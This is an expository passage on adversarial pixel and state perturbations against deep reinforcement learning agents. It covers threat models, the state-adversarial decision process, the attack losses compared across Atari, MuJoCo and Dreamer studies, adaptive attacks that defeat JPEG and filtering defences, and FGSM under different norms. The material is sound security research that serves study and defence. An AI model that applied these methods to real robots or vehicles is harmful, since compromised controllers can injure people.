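# Pixel perturbations of an agent's observations and the gradient-based attacks that find them

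## What the attacker changes, and what it knows

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After the agent takes an action, its environment changes and produces a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Many such agents choose their actions based on images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven Atari 2600 games with the screen image as their only view of the game.

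Adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it, although a person notices no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied this method to trained Atari agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They altered the pixel values entering the network but not the game itself, and the agents' scores dropped sharply. Attacks of this kind are now among the most studied in the field, according to a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

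The victim is the trained agent under attack. At each step, its network receives an observation o, which is an image or a stack of images. The true state is the actual condition of the environment, which in an Atari game is the contents of the emulator's memory. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, an array of small changes, to the observation, so the network receives o + δ while the true state doesn't change.

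### From the screen to the network

Huang and colleagues reused most of the image processing of the 2013 Atari agents. The emulator produces 60 colour frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels with red, green and blue values, or 100,800 numbers per frame. The first step replaces each pixel's three colour values with one luminance (brightness) value. The usual formula, which *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) gives for current Atari code, is Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. The second step shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels, and the third rescales the luminance values to between 0 and 1.

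The last step stacks the newest picture with the three before it. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that stacking several recent frames lets the network infer velocity. The agent picks a new action every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between, so the stack covers about a fifth of a second of play. The result is an array of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

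The network passes that array through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture, and then a layer of 256 units, and outputs one number per available action. The function from observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, is the policy, written π. The return, which is the total reward over an episode, measures how good the policy is. Training usually gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, but Huang and colleagues report undiscounted totals averaged over ten episodes. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

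A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Networks trained with TRPO and A3C, the other two algorithms in the 2017 experiments, output a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from that distribution.

### Where the perturbation enters

An attacker could intervene at several points along this path. The earliest is the scene itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road surface could mislead a car's lane-following policy. Such a change must still mislead the network after lighting, viewing angle and the camera's optics have altered how it appears in the image.

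The attacker can also tamper with the camera or the link that carries its images to the agent. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), the attacker intercepts observations on their way from a simulated battlefield to the agent. The paper suggests that, in practice, compromised sensors could transmit the corrupted data.

An attacker could also edit the stored image before preprocessing, but the conversion to luminance and the resizing then weaken the change. Adding ten levels to a pixel's green value raises its luminance by only 5.87 levels, and resizing combines nearly five screen pixels into each pixel of the smaller image. A stored image also holds only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it cannot represent fractions of a level. These limits don't apply to an attacker who writes directly into the preprocessed array, which is what most papers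 assume.

In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) object that it is too strong to assume the attacker can change the whole stack of frames. Three of the four frames are the agent's memory of earlier observations, and changing them requires write access to the agent's inner workings. Their attacker can read the network's weights but can alter only the newest frame, before the agent stacks it. Each frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so an attacker with write access to the whole stack can give the same frame a different perturbation each time. If the attacker can alter only incoming frames, each perturbation remains in the stack for three more decisions after the one it was meant for.

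Newer agents raise the same issue in another form. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that receives a single 64 by 64 colour image (12,288 numbers) and keeps its memory in a recurrent latent state, an internal array that each new image updates. The attacker may change only the current image, not the latent state, the actions, the rewards or the environment. This is close to the restriction Hussenot and colleagues wanted.

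The point of entry also determines the units in which the size of δ is measured. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets its limit in raw sensor units, before the victim normalises them, whereas most Atari papers use the 0–1 scale. The same numerical limit can therefore allow very different attacks.

### What the attacker knows

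A white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights, so it can compute the network's outputs and gradients for any input. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. Huang and colleagues tested two black-box attackers, one that knows the training algorithm but not the random starting weights, and one that knows neither. Both compute perturbations on a substitute network and apply them to the victim. These perturbations often worked, but were less effective the less the attacker knew. Hussenot and colleagues defend the white-box assumption because an attacker without the weights may be able to train a substitute and attack that. The 2026 robotics paper restricts its attacker further, giving it only recordings of the task done safely.

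All of these attacks happen at test time, after training has ended and the weights are fixed. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the data or rewards from which an agent learns. *WMAttack* (2026) specifies that a test-time attacker must not change the environment's dynamics, the reward function, the weights, the saved checkpoint or the training data.

The attacker also has limited time. Wang and colleagues require their attack to be causal, meaning it uses only current and past observations and computes δ before the next environment step. An attack that needs a minute of computation per frame may still reveal a weakness in a paused simulator, but it is no threat to an agent playing at normal speed.

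### Gradients with respect to pixels

What white-box access buys is the gradient. Training a network already relies on one. It computes how a loss L, a measure of error, would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights θ against that gradient:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here α is the size of the step, and the input stays fixed while the weights move.

The attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input instead. For an output f(o), such as the Q-value of moving the paddle up, the gradient ∇ₒf(o) is an array of the same shape as the observation, which has 28,224 numbers in the Atari case. Each entry is the rate at which f changes as one pixel value in one of the stacked pictures increases. The attacker can therefore raise the Q-value by slightly brightening pixels with positive entries and darkening those with negative ones.

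This calculation takes little compute. Backpropagation works out the weight gradients layer by layer from the output back, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out for image classifiers, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that it only has to continue to the input. One forward and one backward pass give the sensitivity of the output to every pixel. An attacker without gradients would have to nudge the pixels one at a time, which would take 28,224 extra runs of the network for a single frame.

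The attacker wants the victim to get a low return, but it can compute derivatives only through the victim's network. The return also depends on the game, whose code doesn't provide a derivative of the score with respect to a pixel. The attacker therefore has to differentiate a quantity inside the network as a proxy for the return.

### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the situation. The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p (the chance of each next state after an action), and a discount factor γ. The paper's state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a sixth part, B, which assigns to every state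 s a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s.

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary, a function ν, replaces s by some ν(s) in B(s).
3. The agent draws its action a from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

The fourth step uses s, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position. The route would be safe from the reported position, but the car hits a wall because it is somewhere else.

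For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the discounted return to expect from state s satisfies

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

The adversary ν appears only inside the policy π. Everything to the right of π is the ordinary environment, so the attack can lower the return only through the agent's actions. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary shows the agent state 2 when the environment is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in either of the other two. The policy that is best without an adversary then earns no return, while a policy of random actions earns as much as before because it ignores its observations.

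In the Atari experiments of Zhang and colleagues, B(s) contains every input whose values each differ from those of s by at most ε. They also assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The early attacks satisfy this assumption because they compute each perturbation from only the current input and the frozen weights, but the attack of Wang and colleagues does not, because it blends each perturbation with the previous one.

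Attacks that change the environment are modelled differently from attacks that change the agent's observations. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent observes the true state, and the adversary picks unfavourable transition probabilities, for instance by making a robot's leg heavier. In a two-player game, both sides also see the true state, and the opponent's moves change it. To make a Pong agent miss, an attacker could move the ball in the emulator's memory, which would change the game for both players, or draw a false ball into the observation, which would change only the agent's input. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that altered dynamics affect the whole future of an episode, while an altered observation matters only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. The claim about observations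 holds for an agent without memory, but if the agent uses stacked frames or a latent state, a perturbation that doesn't change its current action may still change a later one.

Ordinary sensor noise also leaves the true state unchanged. A standard model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each state yields observations with fixed probabilities. These probabilities do not depend on the policy, and the noise is as likely to push a pixel in a harmless direction as in a harmful one. An adversary instead searches B(s) for the observation that is worst for this particular network.

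### Why tiny changes add up

To limit δ, the attacker or the evaluator needs a measure of its size, a norm, and a largest permitted value, the budget ε. Four measures are in common use:

- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change to any single value.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ0, not strictly a norm, is the number of values changed.

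For δ = (0.01, 0, −0.02) they come to 0.02, about 0.022, 0.03 and 2.

It may seem odd that a change too faint to notice can overturn a decision. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with the simplest possible model, a weighted sum f(o) = w·o = Σ wᵢoᵢ. Adding δ changes the output by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, no term of that sum can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and every term reaches this value if the attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε. The output then moves by

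ε Σ|wᵢ|

that is, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The limit on each pixel does not depend on how many pixels there are, but the sum grows with every one of them.

The Atari network has 28,224 inputs. If their weights average 0.01 in absolute value and ε = 0.001, one pixel contributes an average of 0.00001 to the weighted sum, and all of them together contribute about 0.28. The total may be smaller on a real frame, because a pixel that is already fully black or white can move only one way. Whether this changes the action depends on the preferred action's lead over its rival. If both Q-values were weighted sums, the attack would succeed once ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights exceeded the lead.

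The same sum shows why random noise is so much weaker. If each pixel moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the terms mostly cancel. With n inputs and weights of equal size |w|, noise typically changes the output by ε|w|√n, while the computed perturbation changes it by ε|w|n. For 28,224 inputs, the computed perturbation therefore moves the output √28,224 = 168 times as far as typical noise of the same ℓ∞ size.

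The argument is exact for a linear classifier, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on one that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, a change that is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. They argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough for the argument to apply, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and so are easy to train. The gradient ∇ₒf(o) then replaces the weights w, and the estimate is good as long as the gradient stays roughly the same within the budget. In their tests, a multilayer network misclassified 89.4% of digits perturbed in this way. Training on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on the computed perturbations reduced it to 17.9%.

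## The loss that the attacker differentiates

The digits in those tests came with correct labels, so the obvious target for the attack was to raise the classifier's error on the correct label. A frame of Pong has no such label. Several actions may be equally good, and the reward for a good one may arrive many steps later. The attacker instead differentiates an attack loss L in place of the return. If L is poorly chosen, the attack can raise or lower a number inside the network while the agent keeps scoring.

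### Cross-entropy against the preferred action

Huang and colleagues used the agent's own choice as the label. Let a* be the action with the highest probability on the clean observation o. The attacker raises the cross-entropy

L(o + δ) = −log π(a* | o + δ)

which is zero when the policy gives a* all the probability and grows as that probability falls. Researchers on image classifiers had already used the same device when they lacked the true label. It rests on the assumption that the agent plays well. If the agent was about to make a mistake, raising this loss pushes it away from the mistake.

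The formula needs probabilities, which a DQN does not supply. Its choice of the highest Q-value amounts to a probability of 1 for that action and 0 for the others. A slightly brighter pixel shifts the Q-values a little, but the probabilities stay at exactly 1 and 0 as long as the same action leads. Their derivative with respect to every pixel is therefore zero, except at observations where two actions tie, and there it does not exist. Huang and colleagues get around this by passing the Q-values through a softmax:

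pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T)

The softmax temperature T controls how strongly the probabilities favour the action with the highest Q-value, and Huang and colleagues set it to 1. The resulting probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose three actions have the Q-values 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.11, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each Q-value is that action's probability, minus 1 for a*, which gives −0.43, 0.35 and 0.09. An attacker who follows this gradient lowers the first Q-value and raises the other two, with four times as much weight on the second as on the third.

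The attack therefore pushes the agent mainly toward the runner-up, the mistake that reduces expected return the least. Switching to the second action lowers expected return by 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, while switching to the third lowers it by 1.9. Cross-entropy against a* doesn't distinguish between these mistakes because it depends only on the probability of a*.

The softmax also makes the attack depend on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the Q-values become 20, 15 and 1. At a temperature T of 1, the first action then has a probability of 0.993, and the derivative for the third action falls from 0.09 to less than a hundred-millionth. Setting T to 10 would restore the old numbers.

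How much harm a given rise in the loss does depends on the type of agent. TRPO and A3C agents sample their actions, so a drop in the probability of a good action from 0.57 to 0.40 costs them some return on average. A DQN agent loses nothing until another action overtakes a*. A loss that tracks this event directly is the gap

max over a ≠ a* of Q(o + δ, a) − Q(o + δ, a*)

which Zhang and colleagues use, in a slightly modified form, when they train DQN agents to resist attacks. In the example it starts at −0.5 and turns positive when the agent changes its action. It needs no softmax and no temperature, but it too leads to the runner-up.

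### Aiming for the worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, chose a target instead. Let a_w be the action with the lowest Q-value on the clean observation. The attacker now lowers

L(o + δ) = −log π(a_w | o + δ)

so that the worst action gains probability. In the example, each step pushes the third Q-value up with a weight of 0.91 and the first two down with weights of 0.57 and 0.35. If the attack succeeds, it costs the agent 1.9 of expected return instead of 0.5.

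Success is harder because the perturbation has to close a gap of 1.9 rather than 0.5. If the Q-values were weighted sums of the pixels, and the pixels influenced both gaps equally, the attack would need 3.8 times the budget. With a smaller budget, it may still give the second action the highest Q-value by accident, since it lowers the first action's Q-value faster than the second's. It may also leave the agent's action unchanged on a frame where an untargeted attack would have worked. An attacker with enough time can compute both perturbations and keep the one that leads to the worse action.

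The targeted loss also relies on Q-values that may be wrong. A DQN learns the value of an action by trying it, and a trained agent seldom tries the actions it considers worst. A policy trained with TRPO has no Q-values, and its least probable action may not be its most harmful one. Even an exact Q-value gives the expected return only if the agent follows its ordinary policy after the bad action, and an attacker who perturbs every frame interferes with those later decisions too. Some attackers therefore plan over several frames.

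### Critics and continuous actions

A robot's motor command is a list of real numbers, so there is no second-best action, and the attacker can't find the worst one by checking a short list. Many training algorithms for such tasks use two networks, an actor that maps an observation to an action and a critic that estimates how good that action is. If the critic estimates Q(s, a), the attacker can differentiate it with respect to the action, then backpropagate through the actor to get the gradient with respect to the observation.

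Write s for the true state and ŝ for the version of it that the agent receives. The attacker looks for the ŝ in the permitted set B(s) that minimises

Q(s, π(ŝ))

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the agent's observation ŝ is the product of ∂Q/∂a and ∂π/∂ŝ. The first factor measures how the value of an action in the true state changes with the action, and the second measures how the action changes with the observation.

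Pattanaik and colleagues had used the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), with the false state in both places. This adds the term ∂Q/∂s, which steers the search towards inputs that look like bad situations. A perturbation can then score well by making a standing robot appear to be falling, even if the robot's response does it no harm. The environment is still in state s, so the perturbation can affect it only through the agent's action. Pattanaik and colleagues did compare candidates along the gradient direction using the correct measure, Q(s, π(ŝ)), but the direction itself was wrong. Zhang and colleagues corrected the formula and found the new version more successful.

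Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) use the corrected form in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* to attack an agent that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They hold the critic's state input constant during differentiation, so the gradient passes only through the actor, and then take one step of fixed ℓ2 length against that gradient. Their actor outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the attack uses its mean.

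If the critic has learned poorly, or if its estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, the gradient of this loss leads to actions that are not harmful. The gradient may also be small at the clean observation when the actor is well trained, because training moves the actor towards the action that the critic rates highest, and ∂Q/∂a is zero at such a maximum.

The attacker may also lack a critic, since an agent needs only its actor once training is over. PPO, a widely used successor of TRPO, never learns Q(s, a). Its critic estimates V(s), the expected return from a state under the current policy. To include a critic-based attack on PPO agents for comparison, Zhang and colleagues had to minimise V(ŝ). This has the same flaw as the uncorrected formula, because it finds an input that resembles a state with a low expected return, regardless of what the agent then does.

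### Maximal action difference

An attacker can do without a critic by making the agent act as differently as possible. The maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues raises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action distributions before and after the perturbation,

KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ))

The KL divergence between distributions p and q is the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the actor outputs a Gaussian with mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the observation. The divergence is then

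½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

or half the squared shift of the mean action, with each component measured in units of its normal spread. For a single motor with a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of 0.2 gives ½ × 2² = 2.

The divergence is smooth and reaches its minimum, zero, at the clean observation, so its gradient there is zero. A gradient-based search that starts there never moves, so the attacker must first displace the observation at random. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding Gaussian noise to each gradient step, a procedure known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

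They justify the loss with a theorem. If the attacker can change the agent's action distribution only a little, the agent can lose only a limited amount of return:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ C · max over s and ŝ of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

V is the return without an attack, and Ṽ is the return under the strongest possible attack. D_TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. The constant C is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible absolute value of the reward.

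The theorem gives only limited support for the action-difference loss, so the case for that loss rests on how it performs. The theorem bounds the damage when the action distributions are close, but it does not imply that pushing them apart does damage. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, for example, may switch sides and arrive just as soon. The bound is also very loose. With the common discount factor of 0.99, C is 19,802 times the largest reward. A discounted return can't exceed 100 times the largest reward in either direction, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore useful to an evaluator only if the attacker can shift the action distribution by less than about 0.01.

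### Robust Sarsa

The Robust Sarsa attack uses a critic again, but one that the attacker trains. The victim's policy is fixed, so Zhang and colleagues run the agent, record its states, actions and rewards, and fit a new network Q(s, a) to them. The method takes its name from Sarsa, a learning rule that uses a state, an action, a reward, and the next state and action. The first part of the training loss sums

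[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

over the recorded steps. It is small if the value of each action matches the reward that followed plus the discounted value of what the agent did next.

Such a critic can fit the recordings and still mislead the attacker, because the agent's recorded actions cover few of the alternatives. Its estimate might drop sharply when a motor command changes by a trivial amount, although the robot would barely notice the difference. The second part of the loss penalises these drops. For every recorded action a, it takes the largest value of

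[Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

over all actions â close to a, for example within 0.05 in each component on a 0–1 scale. The permitted distance grows from zero over the course of training. Zhang and colleagues compute an upper bound on the largest value instead of searching for it, and they try several weights for the penalty, keeping the critic that hurts the victim most. The attack then minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)) as before.

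Besides the actor's weights, the attacker needs to be able to run the victim in its environment, or in a good simulator, and see the rewards in order to train the new critic. The recordings come from undisturbed episodes, so the new critic, like the old one, estimates each action's value as if the attack stopped afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues compared the losses on PPO agents that control simulated robots. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a full body. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes for PPO agents with no special training against attacks.

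| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3168 | 4620 | 5271 |
| Random noise | 2915 | 4480 | 5648 |
| Critic (lowers V) | 1799 | 4589 | 5495 |
| Maximal action difference | 1505 | 4469 | 1140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1036 |
| Robust Sarsa and action difference combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

The budget is the same within each column, so the differences between attacks come mostly from the loss. The Walker2d agent appears almost immune to noise, the critic attack and the action-difference attack, but Robust Sarsa cuts its return by four fifths. On Humanoid, lowering V does no measurable harm, as one would expect of a loss that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The gap between attacks persists for agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist them. One of these Hopper agents earned 3523 without an attack, 3666 under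 the critic attack and 1403 under Robust Sarsa.

The inputs in these tests are state vectors, not pixels. Each entry is a physical quantity, such as a joint angle or a speed, and ε limits how much its normalised value can change. Humanoid has 376 entries, far fewer than the 28,224 values in an Atari observation. The same formulas apply to images, but the ranking may differ and the budgets do not carry over.

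### Comparing whole distributions

Many later attacks on continuous control use a simpler measure of difference than the KL divergence. They draw one action from the policy for the clean observation and one for the perturbed observation, and raise the squared difference between the two. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, object that such a gradient reflects two random draws rather than the policy. The agent can also draw a neighbouring action next time that does the job just as well. Their distribution-aware projected gradient descent, DAPGD, uses the Bhattacharyya distance between the full distributions instead:

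−ln ∫ √(π(a|ŝ) π(a|s)) da

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 when they are identical, which makes the distance zero, and close to 0 when they share hardly any actions. Like the KL divergence, this loss has zero gradient at the clean observation, so the attack starts from a copy of the observation with slight Gaussian noise added.

Duan and colleagues trained TRPO agents to drive a simulated car in three navigation tasks. The agents observed readings from lidar, a gyroscope and other sensors, so this test also did not use pixels. With ε = 0.1, 100 steps of DAPGD lowered the average reward in the Goal task from 26.0 to 20.0, while 100 steps of ordinary PGD lowered it to 23.0. Of the other attacks, TPGD, a variant of PGD built on the KL divergence, came closest to DAPGD, lowering the reward to 20.3 in 50 steps.

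Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced the reward of undefended agents by an average of 18.67% more than the best competitor. Most of that average comes from the Button task. Between the best runs of each method, the extra reduction is about 45% in Button but only 6.5% in Goal and 4.8% in Circle. In Goal, the difference is smaller than the reported variation for TPGD.

They also tried the KL divergence and two other measures inside their own attack, and found the Bhattacharyya distance strongest. Its advantage over KL can't be general, because for two Gaussians with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence (0.5 instead of 2 in the single-motor example). A constant factor does not change the sign of any gradient entry, so attacks that step by sign would move identically under both losses. The two losses can give different results only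 if the perturbation also changes the spread of the actions, or by chance. The tests therefore support comparing distributions instead of single draws more firmly than they support this particular distance.

### Losses inside a world model

An attacker has more quantities to choose from when the agent has an internal model of its environment. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares five losses on agents of the Dreamer family, which act from images. A Dreamer agent has a latent state, made up of a random part z and a deterministic part h, that it updates with each new image. The actor and the critic both take this state as input instead of the image. At each update, the agent first predicts the distribution of z from memory alone, which gives the prior p, and then uses the image to compute the posterior q.

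Each of the five losses targets a different point along this path:

- Policy divergence raises the KL divergence between the clean and the perturbed action distribution, as the action-difference attack does.
- Policy entropy raises the entropy of the action distribution, which for a Gaussian depends only on its spread.
- Value suppression lowers V, the critic's estimate for the latent state that the perturbed image produces.
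- Latent drift raises the squared distance of z and h from their clean values.
- Dynamics consistency raises KL(q ‖ p), the mismatch between what the model infers from the image and what it had predicted.

The attacked agents are Dreamer and three variants, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. They share the same path from image to action but learn their latent states with different training losses. Each agent performs 20 tasks. Ten come from MetaWorld, where a simulated robot arm presses buttons, slides plates or closes windows, and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies walk, balance or reach for a target. Without an attack, the agents succeed in at least 97% of the MetaWorld episodes, and their average scores on the Control Suite range from 859 to 943 out of 1,000.

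Each loss is tested in two versions, one with a single gradient step of size ε and one with ten steps of size ε/10, both under an ℓ∞ limit. Results are averages over 20 runs. The tests on timing use limits of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and a test with substitute agents uses limits up to 0.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.04 allows a change of about ten brightness levels out of 255, and 0.12 allows about 31. Zhang, Tan and colleagues require perturbations to be visually imperceptible, but those at the upper end of this range probably are not.

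They summarize the results by the area under the curve of an agent's score against the budget, scaled so that a perfect score at every budget gives 1. The table shows this measure for two of the agents, averaged over tasks and over both versions of each attack. The last column counts the combinations of agent and task, out of 80, in which the loss did the most damage.

| Loss | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite | Strongest in |
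|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.819 | 0.930 | 0.763 | – |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.351 | 0.519 | 0.319 | 12 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.381 | 0.436 | 0.304 | 28 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.350 | 0.427 | 0.313 | 32 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.391 | 0.571 | 0.354 | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.421 | 0.656 | 0.382 | 4 |

All five losses do far more damage than random noise. Value suppression and policy entropy are most often the strongest, but counting wins exaggerates their lead because narrow wins count as much as clear ones. On the Control Suite, value suppression and policy divergence are nearly equal for both agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that attacks on values, latent states and learned dynamics can do as much harm as direct attacks on the policy. The averages support this for values. The two losses specific to world models are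 weaker on average than the other three, although latent drift comes close to policy entropy on the Control Suite.

The success of value suppression is surprising after the PPO experiments, since it too lowers the value of what the agent appears to see. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute it to the critic's role in guiding the agent. But a Dreamer agent uses its critic to train the actor, and at test time the actor picks actions without the critic. The latent state that the actor and critic share is a likelier explanation. An image that makes this state resemble a failing situation changes the input to both, and the change stays in memory for later steps. The PPO agents had no such memory. Similarly, raising policy entropy directly harms an agent that samples its actions, but an agent that always takes the mean action suffers only if the perturbation also moves the mean.

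The comparison may be slightly unfair to policy divergence and latent drift. The published algorithm starts from the clean image without any random displacement, and both losses are at their minimum there if the clean and perturbed calculations start from the same memory. Their gradient is then zero, so the one-step attacks should do nothing, whereas the other three losses have a usable gradient from the start. Yet the one-step attacks did lower the scores. R2-Dreamer's clean result on the Control Suite corresponds to 0.93, so if the one-step attacks were harmless, its average over both versions could not fall below 0.46, but it fell to 0.351 and 0.391. Something supplied a direction, perhaps the random sampling of z, which makes two passes over the same image differ.

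The choice of loss also matters when the attacker lacks the victim's weights. Zhang, Tan and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to the others in a single task, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Perturbations from value suppression and policy entropy transferred best, and those from dynamics consistency transferred worst. They also covered parts of a single frame from this task to find out which areas influenced the action. The target accounted for 3.4% of Dreamer's sensitivity before the attack and 2.1% under attack, and the other three agents showed smaller drops.

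R2-Dreamer was the most robust of the four agents on average, and Dreamer-Pro was the least. Dreamer-Pro succeeds in 97% of clean MetaWorld episodes, but random noise alone reduces its score to 0.626, so its weakness is not specific to computed perturbations.

### Timing and input defences in ARB4WM

On four of the Control Suite tasks, Zhang, Tan and colleagues also varied which frames the attacker perturbed. Under value suppression, R2-Dreamer scored 0.442 when the attacker perturbed every frame, 0.678 when it perturbed only the first half of the episode, and 0.737 when it perturbed only the second half. Attacking the first half was more damaging for all five losses. Attacking every second frame also gave 0.678, but the score rose to 0.890 with every fourth frame and 0.940 with every sixth. Random noise on all frames gave 0.912.

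Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the difference between the halves to the agent's memory, which carries errors from early perturbations into later frames. Their tests don't rule out a simpler cause. A walker that falls over in the first half has to get up again in the second, with or without a memory, so an early attack has more time to reduce the reward. An agent that acts only on the current image would have served as a control. The results for sparse attacks fit the memory explanation better, since several clean frames in a row give the agent a chance to correct its latent state, but the agent can also use them to correct its posture.

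The defences in the study alter each image before the agent receives it. They use JPEG compression, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, or added Gaussian noise. Zhang, Tan and colleagues measure the fraction of the lost score that a defence restores. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the defence lowered the score further. Against an attacker who ignores the defence, compression and the median filter restore the most, because they remove fine patterns and keep coarse shapes.

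An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the loss. If the defence applies a function d to the observation, the attacker differentiates L(d(o + δ)) instead of L(o + δ). JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Compression and filtering then lose much of their benefit. Gaussian noise loses less, but only because it restored little of the agent's performance to begin with, and in some cases made it worse.

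The benefit also depends on the task. It was greatest when the robot arm had to slide a plate, whose outline survives blurring, and smallest when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The pole is a thin line in the image, so a filter that smooths away the perturbation can blur the pole too.

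## One-step attacks under three norms

After choosing a loss, the attacker must find the perturbation within the budget that changes it most. An Atari observation has 28,224 values to adjust, far too many to try combinations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, instead replaces the loss with a linear approximation and solves exactly for the perturbation that changes the approximation most. This takes one forward pass, one backward pass and one step.

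### The linear problem and its solutions

Write g for the gradient ∇ₒL(o) at the clean observation. For a small perturbation,

L(o + δ) ≈ L(o) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximize the sum while keeping the norm of δ within ε. An attacker who wants to lower the loss, as in a targeted attack, replaces g with −g.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the solution is the same as for a weighted sum, with the gradient g in place of the weights:

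δ = ε sign(g)

Here sign(g) replaces each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0. The loss rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. This attack is the original FGSM. It moves a value with a tiny gradient as far as one with a huge gradient, because each value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change.

Under an ℓ2 limit, all the values share one budget, and large changes are disproportionately expensive. Moving one pixel by 0.2 costs as much as moving four pixels by 0.1 each. It therefore pays to spread the changes, with more for the pixels that have larger gradients. The sum Σ gᵢδᵢ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points along g:

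δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂

The loss rises by about ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

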